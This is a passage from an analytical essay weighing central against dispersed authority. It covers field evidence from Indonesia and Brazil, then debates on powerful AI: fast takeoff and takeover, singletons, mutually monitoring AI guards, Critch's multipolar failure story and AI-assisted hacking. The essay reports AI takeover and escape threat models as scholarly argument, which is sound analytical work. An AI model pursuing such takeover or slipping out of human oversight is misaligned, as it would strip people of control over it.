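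The audits had limits too. About a fifth of the money still went missing, and relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, perhaps because officials replaced theft with favours. Auditors mostly found poor paperwork, and prosecutions were rare. But the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, and audits had the greatest effect where the village head faced an election within two years. Central inspection seems to have worked partly by giving local voters information they could act on.

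### Who handed out the comment forms

Elite capture occurs when locally powerful people use a shared institution for their own purposes. Olken could measure it because he also randomized how the comment forms reached people. Schools distributed them in some villages, and neighbourhood heads, who were affiliated with the village government, distributed them in others.

Forms handed out by the schools cut missing money by roughly 5 to 9 points, although some of these estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance. Forms handed out by the neighbourhood heads did not reduce it. People who returned the heads' forms rated the project more favourably, even though more money was missing in their villages, probably because the heads had given the forms to people who would not complain.

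*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed the same trial and separated the villages by whether they also expected an audit. The table gives the average percentage of money missing. "Participation" means invitations sent through schools, with or without comment forms.

| | No guaranteed audit | Guaranteed audit |
|---|---|---|
| No help with participation | 30.3 | 19.2 |
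| Participation through schools | 21.2 | 20.1 |

Where no audit was coming, participation that bypassed the village government worked nearly as well as an audit and, by Gonzalez and colleagues' estimate, was almost three times as cost-effective. Adding participation to an audit brought no further benefit. Encouraging participation led people to raise more problems at meetings only where no audit was guaranteed, possibly because villagers elsewhere expected the auditors to deal with the problems. This reanalysis divides the trial into small groups, so the exact figures are uncertain.

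Olken's trial is often cited as evidence that central control works better, but part of the advantage it found was over village participation that local officials had captured. However, an outside researcher had to arrange for the comment forms to bypass those officials, and a village whose leaders control every channel for complaints may be unable to do that itself.

### Satellite alerts in the Amazon

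Central control achieved much more in the Brazilian Amazon. Since 2004 Brazil's National Institute for Space Research has run DETER, which uses satellite images to issue alerts about new clearings in near real time. The alerts go to Ibama, the federal environmental agency, which can send inspectors to issue fines and seize equipment. Before DETER, Ibama depended heavily on tips from the public.

The effect of enforcement is hard to measure because inspectors go where clearing is worst, so places with more clearing also tend to receive more fines. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) addresses this problem using cloud cover. DETER could not detect clearing through clouds, so places under heavy cloud received fewer fines for reasons that had little to do with how much people wanted to clear. Comparing cloudier places and years with less cloudy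 ones therefore shows how much enforcement reduced clearing, but the comparison must account for rain, which can also slow clearing directly.

They estimate that enforcement prevented more than 22,000 square kilometres of clearing per year in their sample, an area slightly larger than Wales. They found no sign that clearing had moved to neighbouring areas, whereas some seems to have moved in the Ugandan monitoring trial. In an earlier estimate by the same team, reported in Climate Policy Initiative's *How better monitoring and law enforcement saved 60000 km2 of the Amazon*, people cleared 41,500 square kilometres from 2007 to 2011 and would have cleared 59,500 more without the alert-based policy. Araujo, Possebom and Setti (2025), in *DETERring more than Deforestation*, used cloud cover in a similar way and found that enforcement also reduced homicides.

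DETER is an early case of machine sensing that made central control work. It let Brazil's inspectors learn of a clearing in time to catch the people responsible, whereas China's planners in 1959 often needed more than a year to verify a harvest. This answers much of Hayek's objection that information reaches central planners too late, at least for losses as visible from space as deforestation.

But the alerts were useful only if the government acted on them. Jair Bolsonaro, who became president in 2019, had campaigned against Ibama's fines, and his government weakened enforcement. In August 2019 it dismissed the head of the space institute after a dispute over figures that showed deforestation rising. The satellites kept producing alerts, but by the institute's annual survey, clearing rose from about 7,500 square kilometres in the year to July 2018 to about 13,000 in the year to July 2021.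 After Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to office in 2023 and strengthened enforcement, clearing fell to about 6,300 square kilometres in the year to July 2024 and about 5,800 the following year.

Politics was only one cause, since clearing had already begun to rise after 2012 and farm prices matter too. Still, one election could weaken enforcement across the whole region at once. In an average year, central enforcement can save far more forest than local efforts would, yet still do little to contain errors. The Indigenous territories with full legal title offered some protection that did not depend on each year's alerts, although they too needed federal help against armed intruders.

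### When division fails

Dividing authority does harm when the costs of a local decision fall on outsiders who have no say in it, as happened downstream of Brazil's county borders. It also does harm when several centres can each sell access to the same resource. Indonesia's districts did not make their mistakes independently. When one district split, the others in its province immediately cut more trees, apparently because they expected its extra timber to lower prices later.

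This second danger complicates the argument that exit protects people. Lakewood's freedom to switch police providers encouraged Los Angeles County to serve the city well. Indonesian logging companies could also move between districts, which gave district heads a reason to ask for smaller bribes and allow more logging. Competition between centres helps those who can choose among them, and people harmed by the logging usually don't have that choice.

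Dividing authority also fails to protect people when local elites control information or complaints. A villager cannot appeal to a neighbouring village about a thieving headman, so some outside authority has to be able to investigate. A single centre is not necessarily better, because a national elite can capture a ministry, as Suharto's associates did.

### Were these systems only fragmented?

Supporters of polycentric power are only partly right if they reply that these cases show fragmentation, with local bodies not nested inside effective larger ones. According to *Political Economy and Conservation* (Olken 2023), Indonesia's national government still set the forest rules and controlled final permits and conservation zones. The Javanese road projects had even more layers. Village meetings had to approve the accounts before each new payment, and a provincial unit investigated complaints.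 More than a quarter of the money still went missing where an audit was not guaranteed.

Shared rules and several layers of government were therefore not enough. The reply is more plausible if nesting also requires a higher body that can detect violations and act on them. The audited villages had such a body, but Indonesia's districts had none for illegal logging.

Brazil offers a more direct test, because it began to set up river basin committees in which counties, states, the federal government and water users negotiate. Without a committee, pollution rose by about 2.1 percent for each kilometre closer to the downstream border. With one, it rose by about 0.3 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. Lipscomb and Mobarak call this result suggestive, which may overstate it, because only 23 stations had a committee during the study and the margin of error on the difference was more than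 four points either way. The test would probably not have detected even a complete elimination of the border effect.

They also write that the effect disappears where neighbouring mayors belong to the same party. Their table of estimates does not support this, since the slope differs by only about 0.1 points between matched and unmatched mayors.

Critics can refute the reply only if its supporters name the features of a properly nested system in advance, such as a basin-wide body with its own monitoring data and the power to fine a county. The 2010 review of Ostrom's principles did something like this. It coded nested layers separately from success and found only a weak link between the two.

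A supporter who accepts such a test must concede that if local bodies need an outside inspector with real powers, someone can capture or disable that inspector, as happened in the Amazon. Polycentric systems would then need more than one inspector, for example a state prosecutor or an independent satellite service that could act when the federal agency did not.

Brazil's committees have now existed long enough to allow a better test than Lipscomb and Mobarak could run. If pollution still rises towards county borders in basins where a committee has for a decade had data and the power to impose penalties, nesting has not solved the problem it is supposed to solve.

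## 1988 to 2022: one world authority or many centres as an answer to powerful AI

A Brazilian river basin can have a committee above its counties and a federal government above the committee, but the world's states have no authority above them. Some writers on powerful AI think the world will need one. Others fear such an authority more than the dangers it would be meant to prevent. Hayek's ideas entered this dispute early, through computer science.

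In *Markets and Computation* (1988), the software researcher Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed that programs should trade with one another. An operating system normally allocates processor time by fixed rules. In their design, all memory and processor time has an owner, who charges for it. Each program pays for what it uses and charges the programs it serves, and the end user pays the total. Bidding determines which program runs first, so a scheduler doesn't need information about what each program is for. For example, if a flood forecast and a routine backup both need the processor at noon, the forecast outbids the backup, which waits until the price falls.

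Miller and Drexler argued, as Hayek had about economies, that the knowledge of which tasks are worth their cost is spread among thousands of programmers. But bargaining has a cost too, and the economist Ronald Coase had used this to explain, in part, why firms exist alongside markets. For a small enough task, bargaining would cost more than the processor time, so Miller and Drexler expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

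Markets are easier to run inside a computer because a program cannot read a file it has no access to, whereas the law can only punish a thief afterwards. Miller and Drexler also noted that programs need not pollute or otherwise affect anyone who has not consented. That assumption removes the spillovers that did so much damage on Brazil's rivers. The assumption is reasonable for programs sharing a processor but not for AI agents that run factories.

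### Could one project outgrow everyone else?

Trade among AI systems restrains them only while each still needs the others. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one system could stop needing the others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

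Hanson (2008), in *AI Go Foom*, summarized his opponent's case that a single computer might go in days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. In this account, a machine can rewrite its own code and redesign its hardware, which people cannot do with their brains. As it gets smarter it gets better at this, so its growth speeds up, and a system that grows faster eventually overtakes any rival.

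Yudkowsky restated this as a threshold: whether each improvement makes more than one further improvement possible, on average. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to ten in total, including itself, and then progress stops. If it is 1.1, each round brings 10 percent more improvements than the last, and the fiftieth brings more than 100 times as many as the first. He thought that using computers to build better computers had stayed below the threshold, and that an AI able to understand and redesign itself could cross it.

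He also thought trade limited how fast one project could pull ahead. A software company can write better programs, but it still buys chips and electricity from firms that its discoveries do not improve. In Yudkowsky's *Total Nano Domination*, a project that makes everything it needs has no such limit, and small leads become dangerous. If it runs simulated researchers at 10,000 times human speed, a lead of fifty minutes equals almost a year of research at human speed.

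Hanson argued from economic history that growth had greatly accelerated three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and that another acceleration might cut the world economy's doubling time to about a month. But he expected this growth to be spread across many groups, because progress usually consists of many modest innovations by groups that trade with and copy one another. He thought futurists tended to overrate how much a small group could make for itself.

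Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had strong evidence. Yudkowsky relied heavily on an analogy with evolution, which he admitted was good only for qualitative predictions. Hanson relied on three past accelerations in growth, which are a tiny sample, and a growth curve does not show what causes growth. He also expected the first AIs of human ability to be copies of human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, and that the researcher Paul Christiano has since taken over the defence of gradual growth. But Hanson's argument about trade does not depend on brain copies.

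### A single agency at the top

If one project did pull far enough ahead, whoever controlled it could form a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as an agency that can, in practice, stop any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. A world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify, as could a moral code if people everywhere enforced it against those who broke it.

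A singleton could end arms races and stop one group from using a decisive technology against everyone else. But if it goes bad, all of civilization goes bad. When a single state ruins itself today, other states may overtake or invade it, its people can emigrate, and its reformers can point to better-run countries. A singleton has no neighbours, so none of this could happen. Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it. But those societies would have only delegated independence, like the canal managers under the water authority.

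He thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, partly because human organization has grown from bands to states to international bodies. That trend is weak evidence, since it could just as well stop at several large powers.

### When one failure is enough

Bostrom later gave a stronger reason for central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines what would have happened if physicists had found a way to make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Any capable student could then have destroyed a city, and some of the world's billions of people would have done so.

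Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing acts that almost everyone condemns, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary enough that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

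If actors err independently, dispersing power makes this kind of disaster more likely. In the earlier example of ten centres, all ten had to fail to ruin the whole country, but here one failure is enough, as with the dyke. If each of n actors has a chance p of causing the disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table assumes that p is one in a million.

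| Actors with the means | Chance of disaster in a year | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | almost certain |

The means may also spread. If 1,000 actors have them in the first year and the number doubles every year, the chance of disaster is 3 percent within five years and 64 percent within ten. Making every actor half as dangerous would delay this by only one year, because the number of actors would double in that time.

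Bostrom's remedy is policing that stops almost every attempt at mass killing. He describes a world where everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI reviews the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. Even if the police stopped 99 attempts in 100, the yearly risk would still be 1 percent if a million people had the means. The policing would also have to cover every country, since one state that refused could shelter an attacker who killed billions. Some vulnerabilities would therefore require strong global governance as well as surveillance.

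Such an authority could itself become a permanent tyranny. Suppose it stopped every attack but had a 1 percent chance of becoming one each year. If the tyranny were as bad as the disaster the authority was meant to prevent, this would be no safer than leaving 10,000 actors unpoliced, though much safer than leaving a million. Bostrom acknowledges this kind of danger but leaves it out of his analysis, so he gives a reason for central control without judging whether it is better overall.

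The table's figures also hold only if each attempt succeeds and nobody can contain the damage. A vaccine or a secure computer network could lower the figures without anyone watching the whole population.

### Guards that watch one another

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann looked for protection that did not depend on a single guardian. They agreed with Bostrom that one AI suddenly pulling ahead was more likely than many rising gradually. Bostrom proposed giving that AI good goals. They replied that people able to do this could instead stop it from taking over and deploy many AIs with different aims for different owners. Their model was the United States Constitution, whose drafters set offices against one another to avoid tyranny rather than rely on finding a perfect ruler.

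This reply is incomplete because a company can set its own AI's goals without anyone's consent, but to divide the power it must give up its lead to rivals. If the many AIs were copies of one system, they would also share its faults.

Checks among AIs fail if one can break into the others, so the plan depends on secure computers. Peterson and colleagues pointed to seL4, an operating system core whose security has been mathematically proved. Such a proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, as long as the chip matches the one the proof assumes. Peterson and colleagues doubted that industry would adopt secure systems in time, because an extra cost of even 3 percent deters most buyers.

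For advanced weapons, they proposed a network of machines that monitor one another, alert people only when they detect agreed warning signs, and disable any machine that breaks the rules. They wrote that it would maintain "an effective monopoly of force". It is close to a singleton by Bostrom's definition, which allows for a self-enforcing code, but with the important difference that no single office would run it. They also saw that a country able to deploy its own system first might attack before the others were ready, and they had no simple answer.

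The three developed the approach in a book, *Gaming the Future* (2022), which puts more weight on cryptography and on contracts that software enforces.

### Failure among competing AI systems

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how people could lose control even if no AI ever dominates the others. In one of his stories, companies automate their management because those that do so outcompete the rest. Automated companies find it easier to deal with one another than with firms run by people, and in time they mine, build and ship mostly for each other. Regulators and shareholders can no longer follow what the companies are doing, and production gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

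Nobody in this story intends the result, and a company that held back would lose business to the others. Critch concluded that fixing any one system would achieve little, because another would take over its role. This is Hardin's tragedy of the commons on the scale of the world economy. It also fits Bostrom's typology, as a vulnerability in which a great many actors each do slight damage that adds up to devastation.

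Christiano objected that this is still mostly a story about AI systems that fail to serve their owners, because a system that really served its shareholders would warn them that they were about to run out of air. This is a good objection, but a warning would not remove the incentive to continue, just as it would not for Hardin's herders. The companies in the story lack a shared limit, which a treaty or a regulator might set without controlling everything else.

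### Lessons from trade and climate treaties

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew on the history of treaties to ask whether one international body should oversee AI. Such a body would be far weaker than a singleton. Their main example of a strong one is the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has so much influence that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules.

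Separate treaties can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, but from 1987 it encouraged the use of HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost thirty years to agree on a correction. Taking part in a single body also costs less than taking part in many, which matters most to poor countries and campaign groups.

One argument Cihon and colleagues give against centralization is that central bodies are slow to create and hard to change. The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. Tariff talks among 19 countries took eight months in 1947, while a round among 125 parties that began in 1986 took 91 months. Both rounds took place under the same agreement, so the comparison mainly shows that talks take longer with more parties. A stronger argument is that several separate bodies would all have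 to fail at once to do as much harm as the failure of one central body. A central body that survives but doesn't work may also block better ones.

Treaties also tend to have either many members or strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change dropped most legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The states that lead in AI may be just as unwilling to accept strict rules. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's proposal, which in the worst cases needs every state to accept them.

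Having several bodies lets governments take an issue to whichever one suits them. Rich countries moved intellectual property rules from one United Nations agency to another and then to the WTO, despite protests from poorer countries. But campaigners against landmines won a ban by moving to a new forum. Separate bodies can also come to coordinate, as many trade agreements did before they merged into the WTO, though this took decades.

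Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They recommended first monitoring whether the existing bodies conflict, cooperate and fill gaps. Their cases illustrate what can happen, but not how often it does. Waiting is risky if Yudkowsky was right about how fast AI could advance, because governments might have no time to act on what they learned.

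### The record up to December 2026

Hanson's side assumes a leading AI project will keep needing the rest of the economy, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom think one could break away. So far, events have fit Hanson's view better. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index run by the tester Artificial Analysis in October 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took it the next month. The best open-weight models were only months behind. Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to share little because their designs would differ, but developers now commonly train models on the outputs of stronger ones. This close race is the background to the debate over whether governments should merge the leading projects or keep several.

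The evidence on self-improvement is less clear. AI already writes most of the leading companies' code. Yet Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens after AI passes a threshold, so a close race before then is only weak evidence against it.

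The case for many centres depends on defence holding against attack, and the case for one world authority is strongest if it doesn't. Peterson and colleagues predicted that software able to find unknown security flaws would probably arrive before AI with general human-level ability, and that existing computer systems would not withstand it. Such software now exists. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access.

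Real networks have not collapsed. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it saw. This weakens the prediction of collapse, but many organizations do not follow good practice.

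Software is also a poor guide to engineered diseases, because nobody can fix weaknesses in the human body as quickly as programmers can patch software. The fact that no small group has devastated civilization since Bostrom published his hypothesis is very weak evidence against it. Even if the risk were 1 percent a year, there would be a 93 percent chance of seven years passing without a disaster.

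The case for one authority also assumes that it can be trusted for a very long time. No world authority over AI exists to test this, and the evidence from national governments is mixed. In 1959 China's leadership ignored its own defence minister's warning of famine. Brazil's government weakened enforcement of its forest laws after one election and restored it after another, a correction that a singleton might never face. Human rulers have needed other people to carry out their orders, and AI may remove that need. If the authority were an AI, its makers would have to rely on alignment methods that are still imperfect. The many AIs that Peterson and colleagues wanted to guard one another would depend on the same methods.

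## 2018 to 2026: whether AI gives a central decision-maker local knowledge

Hayek argued that a central authority cannot know local conditions. If he was right, even a well-meaning authority could do great harm. Sensors and machine learning have weakened his argument, and economists disagree about how much of it still holds.

Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018), in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, used an example to show who gains when local knowledge moves to a centre. A wholesaler develops products, and a retailer learns what customers want. Neither can sell anything without the other, and no contract can specify how hard each should work, so they split the revenue equally. Because each gets only half of the extra revenue from working harder, both work less than would be best for the pair. Then new software gives the wholesaler everything the retailer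 knew. She no longer has to bargain with him, so she hires him to do the ideal amount of work and pays him just enough to make the job worth taking.

The table shows the results, multiplied by 96 to avoid fractions.

| | Retailer holds the local knowledge | Wholesaler holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 24 | 48 |
| Cost of each party's effort | 3 | 12 |
| Wholesaler's gain after costs | 9 | 24 |
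| Retailer's gain after costs | 9 | 0 |
| Total gain | 18 | 24 |

The total gain rises by a third, but the retailer gets none of the increase. He works twice as hard and still takes home 12. His knowledge had protected him, much as a canal association has bargaining power while only its gatekeeper knows where the banks leak.

Brynjolfsson and Benzell's real example is Walmart's arrival in Independence, Iowa. The mayor recalled the company saying that it would build in a nearby town if not in his. In 1985, its first full year, the store sold $10 million of goods, while the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million. A dozen local businesses closed over the next four years. Walmart's threat did not depend on data, however, so the case is better evidence that the town lost bargaining power than that information technology caused the loss.

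### A well-informed centre in Ukraine

The economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in Project Syndicate in 2023 that one challenge AI poses to Hayek is the hope that it will let planners work out the best use of everything. Acemoglu doubted that it could, because people create much of the relevant information as they adapt to change. He also thought that giving planners so much power would be dangerous even if their calculations were right. His example was the famine that killed about five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his view, Stalin had all the information he needed and used it to take as much grain as he could.

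Timely harvest figures might have saved many Chinese villagers in 1959 if the leadership had been willing to act on them, but in Ukraine they would have helped Stalin find more grain to seize.

The other challenge is that markets may no longer keep knowledge dispersed either. Alphabet and Microsoft were leading the development of AI, and Acemoglu could imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from a single model. He concluded that governments may now have to regulate to keep information and power dispersed, although people had long cited Hayek against regulation. The lead in AI has since passed between several companies, so the duopoly he worried about has not formed, but a few companies still supply most of the leading models.

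### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig published a model in 2025 of when central control would produce more. In the model, a franchise consists of a headquarters and two cafés, each with a manager. The three parties first choose who will own the cafés. Each then makes an investment that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce together and divide the proceeds. They cooperate at this last stage whoever owns the cafés, so ownership affects output only by changing how much they invest beforehand.

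They divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, so each party receives the average of what it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. In three of the six orders, a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she can produce alone, because the managers cannot work together without headquarters. In one order she joins second, after headquarters, and in two she joins last. Her share is therefore one half of what she can produce alone, plus one sixth of what she adds to headquarters, plus one third of what she adds to headquarters and the other manager together.

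Suppose first that a manager cannot pass on what she knows, and that her café's ovens are worthless without that knowledge. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the ovens without the manager, so its effort is the same whoever owns them. But a manager who owns her café could run it alone if bargaining failed. Each improvement she makes raises what she could earn alone, so she invests more. Local ownership therefore produces more, however large the gains from coordination are. Hayek reached the same conclusion by considering who could make good decisions rather than who had a reason to work.

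Now suppose AI turns the manager's knowledge into data that headquarters can own along with the ovens. Let v be the value of a little extra effort by a manager who works with headquarters and one café. If headquarters controls both cafés and coordinates them, the same effort is worth λ (lambda) times v. If the manager works alone in a café she owns, the effort is worth α (alpha) times v, where α is between 0 and 1.

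Under local ownership, the parts of her reward that depend on ownership come to v/6 + αv/2. Under central ownership she has nothing to fall back on, but she gets λv/6. The second amount is larger when

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always invests at least as much when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold everyone invests more and output is higher. If managers can achieve half as much alone as with headquarters, coordination has to make their effort more than 2.5 times as valuable. If they can achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough.

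### Ten cafés and limited attention

Headquarters may own all the data and still be unable to use it, because people can think about only so much at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore add a limit. Of n similar cafés, headquarters can process the information from only k. Central ownership is then sure to produce more if

λ > (n / k) × (1 + α(n + 1)/(n − 1))

The table gives the threshold for λ when there are ten cafés.

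| Cafés headquarters can process | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

With α at 0.5, central ownership is favoured only if λ exceeds about 3.2 when headquarters can process records from five cafés, or about 1.6 when it can process records from all ten. AI could therefore favour central ownership by letting headquarters use the records it already has, even if it discovers nothing new about any café.

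Part of that drop comes from the formula's harsh assumption that if headquarters owns a café but cannot process its information, the café adds nothing when its manager and headquarters work together. A sensible owner would let the manager carry on as before. If such cafés kept their ordinary value, the threshold would fall only from about 2.2 to 1.6.

The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership may produce more even below the threshold, for example if headquarters' own investment matters much more than the managers'. As the threshold falls, the model has more cases in which central ownership is certain to produce more, but this does not show where local ownership stops being better.

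The model measures only joint output, with no term for a headquarters that cheats its managers or a bad recipe that goes out to all ten cafés at once. It therefore bears on the claim that divided power performs better on average. Someone who values divided power as protection against ruin and abuse could accept the whole model without giving up that view. Outside the model, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that large firms can lobby more effectively and control what people read, and that people may invest less in education if AI makes it less rewarding.

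### Cookies, Walmart and the rover on Mars

Their evidence that centralization is already happening comes mostly from American retailing. In the 1980s, the chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said the store manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Across the industry, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017.

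The Mrs. Fields case fits the theory closely, because headquarters took over decisions that managers used to make. The market share figures are weaker evidence, because a chain can grow large and still let its managers choose their stock, and small shops close for many reasons besides computers. Most of the change also came before the kind of AI the model is about.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that could keep decisions local. They write that people may remain better at reading faces and handling rare cases, but expect this advantage to shrink. Distance also matters. A signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to steer itself. Laws may require a human judge or pilot to decide, regardless of expense, and competition law can stop firms from merging.

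The rover is a poor example of divided power because, although it steers itself, it still pursues NASA's goals and NASA can reprogram it. Slow signals only justify delegating tasks, whereas competition law divides power by keeping the authority to decide with separate parties.

### Goldfarb's reply

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the model, Avi Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well move knowledge away from the center. In a franchise, the hard-to-copy skills are often at headquarters, where staff understand marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already covers many local decisions. An independent restaurant owner with advanced AI could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large chain does. Goldfarb cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which individuals using AI performed as well as teams without it.

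His argument fits the model, because AI that teaches a manager what headquarters knows increases α, which is what she can achieve alone. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in the franchise with two cafés, the threshold for λ rises from 1.6 to 3.4. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig had allowed for this possibility, but they expected coordination to matter more wherever the cafés' decisions strongly affect one another. The two sides therefore disagree about whether AI will increase the value of coordination faster than it increases what people can do alone, and neither has measured this.

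Goldfarb's view also requires that AI spread widely. He notes that 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024, and that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason to expect adoption to slow. He thinks competition between developers and the availability of open models will matter a great deal. He does not assume the outcome would be good, because widely available AI would also help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons.

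He points to Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which give millions of small sellers tools for payments and deliveries while leaving business decisions to them. The sellers are only partly independent, because either platform can change its fees or remove them. Similarly, a canal association that got its forecasts from a water ministry's AI would know far more than before, but it could lose the forecasts if it quarrelled with the ministry.

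One study supports both sides. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant helped customer service workers by giving them useful background on the problem they were handling. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the study as evidence that machines can extract know-how from skilled workers, which helps whoever owns the machine. But the assistant also passed knowledge to the workers who used it.

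### Knowledge that comes from deciding

Both sides of that exchange treat local knowledge as something that already exists and can be moved. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, an essay replying partly to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, argues that people create much of it by acting. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 despite objections from the rest of his company and surveys that had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. The essay argues that no dataset could have contained the demand for the Walkman, because people came to want it partly as a result of its existence.

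Morita is an odd example of local decision-making, since he led a large company and overruled the people below him. The case is better evidence for having many companies. A single national planner who trusted the surveys would have had no reason to make a Walkman, and nobody else could have tried.

A central authority could also learn by trial. An AI running the river basin might test a different watering schedule on each canal and compare the harvests, perhaps more carefully than three associations would. But it would test only the options it rated as worth testing, while an independent association can try one that everyone else considers foolish.

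The essay also argues that AI cannot replace a bank manager who senses from a borrower's manner that something is wrong, because any training data reflects someone's earlier choice about what to record. This is less convincing, since predictions about what machines will never learn have often been wrong. The essay concedes that cars now drive themselves, although Polanyi had thought that studying the theory of the motorcar could never replace a driver's skill.

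If people learn by deciding, they may stop learning when AI decides for them. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this. In the model, each person needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Studying a particular case also adds a little to what everyone knows. A farmer who works out why his seedlings died learns about his own field and gives his neighbours a clue about theirs. When AI tells him what to plant, he investigates less, because he has no reason to take his neighbours' benefit into account.

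They measure general knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the community's best estimate. Suppose precision is 4 and one generation's effort adds 2, making 6. The variance is then 1/6. Before the next generation, the world changes, which adds 1/12 to the variance and brings it to 1/4. Precision returns to 4, so knowledge holds steady. If AI advice halves the contribution from effort, precision gradually falls to 3. But people with less general knowledge also gain less from studying their own cases, so effort falls further, and under some conditions general knowledge eventually disappears.

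In the model, general knowledge collapses completely only if people are very sensitive to rewards. When little general knowledge is left, a 1 percent fall in the reward for effort has to cut effort by more than 4 percent. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured this sensitivity. It also objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. That assumption is hard to defend now that AI can predict protein structures. In an extended version of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate some general knowledge, and the decline then stops above zero.

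Some evidence supports the milder effect. Activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell as people turned to AI for help. This shows that people contribute less to one shared store of knowledge, but not that programmers know less.

The model also implies that pooling more of what people discover always helps. Whether this favours one AI that learns from everybody depends on what the AI pools. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each start with one independent observation and then keep averaging their beliefs with those of people around them. An AI trains on these beliefs and reports a combined answer, which people absorb into the beliefs it trains on next. Ideally, every original observation would get equal weight. If the AI retrains too quickly, it keeps counting the views of groups that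 already have too much influence, and no way of weighting its data reliably improves learning across different communities.

Separate AIs, each trained on people who know a particular subject, improved learning in every setting studied. Replacing them with one global AI made learning worse on at least one subject, though it could still improve others. The result is theoretical, but it gives canal associations a reason to train systems on their own records even if a larger shared system is available.

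### An AI that shares out a common pool

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested an AI manager on real people. Four players shared a pool that started at its maximum of 200 units, and the game ended if the pool ran out. In each round, a manager divided units from the pool among the players, who each chose how much to return and kept the rest as earnings. Returned units grew by 40 percent before going back into the pool. If the manager handed out everything, the players had to return about 71 percent of it to keep the pool from shrinking.

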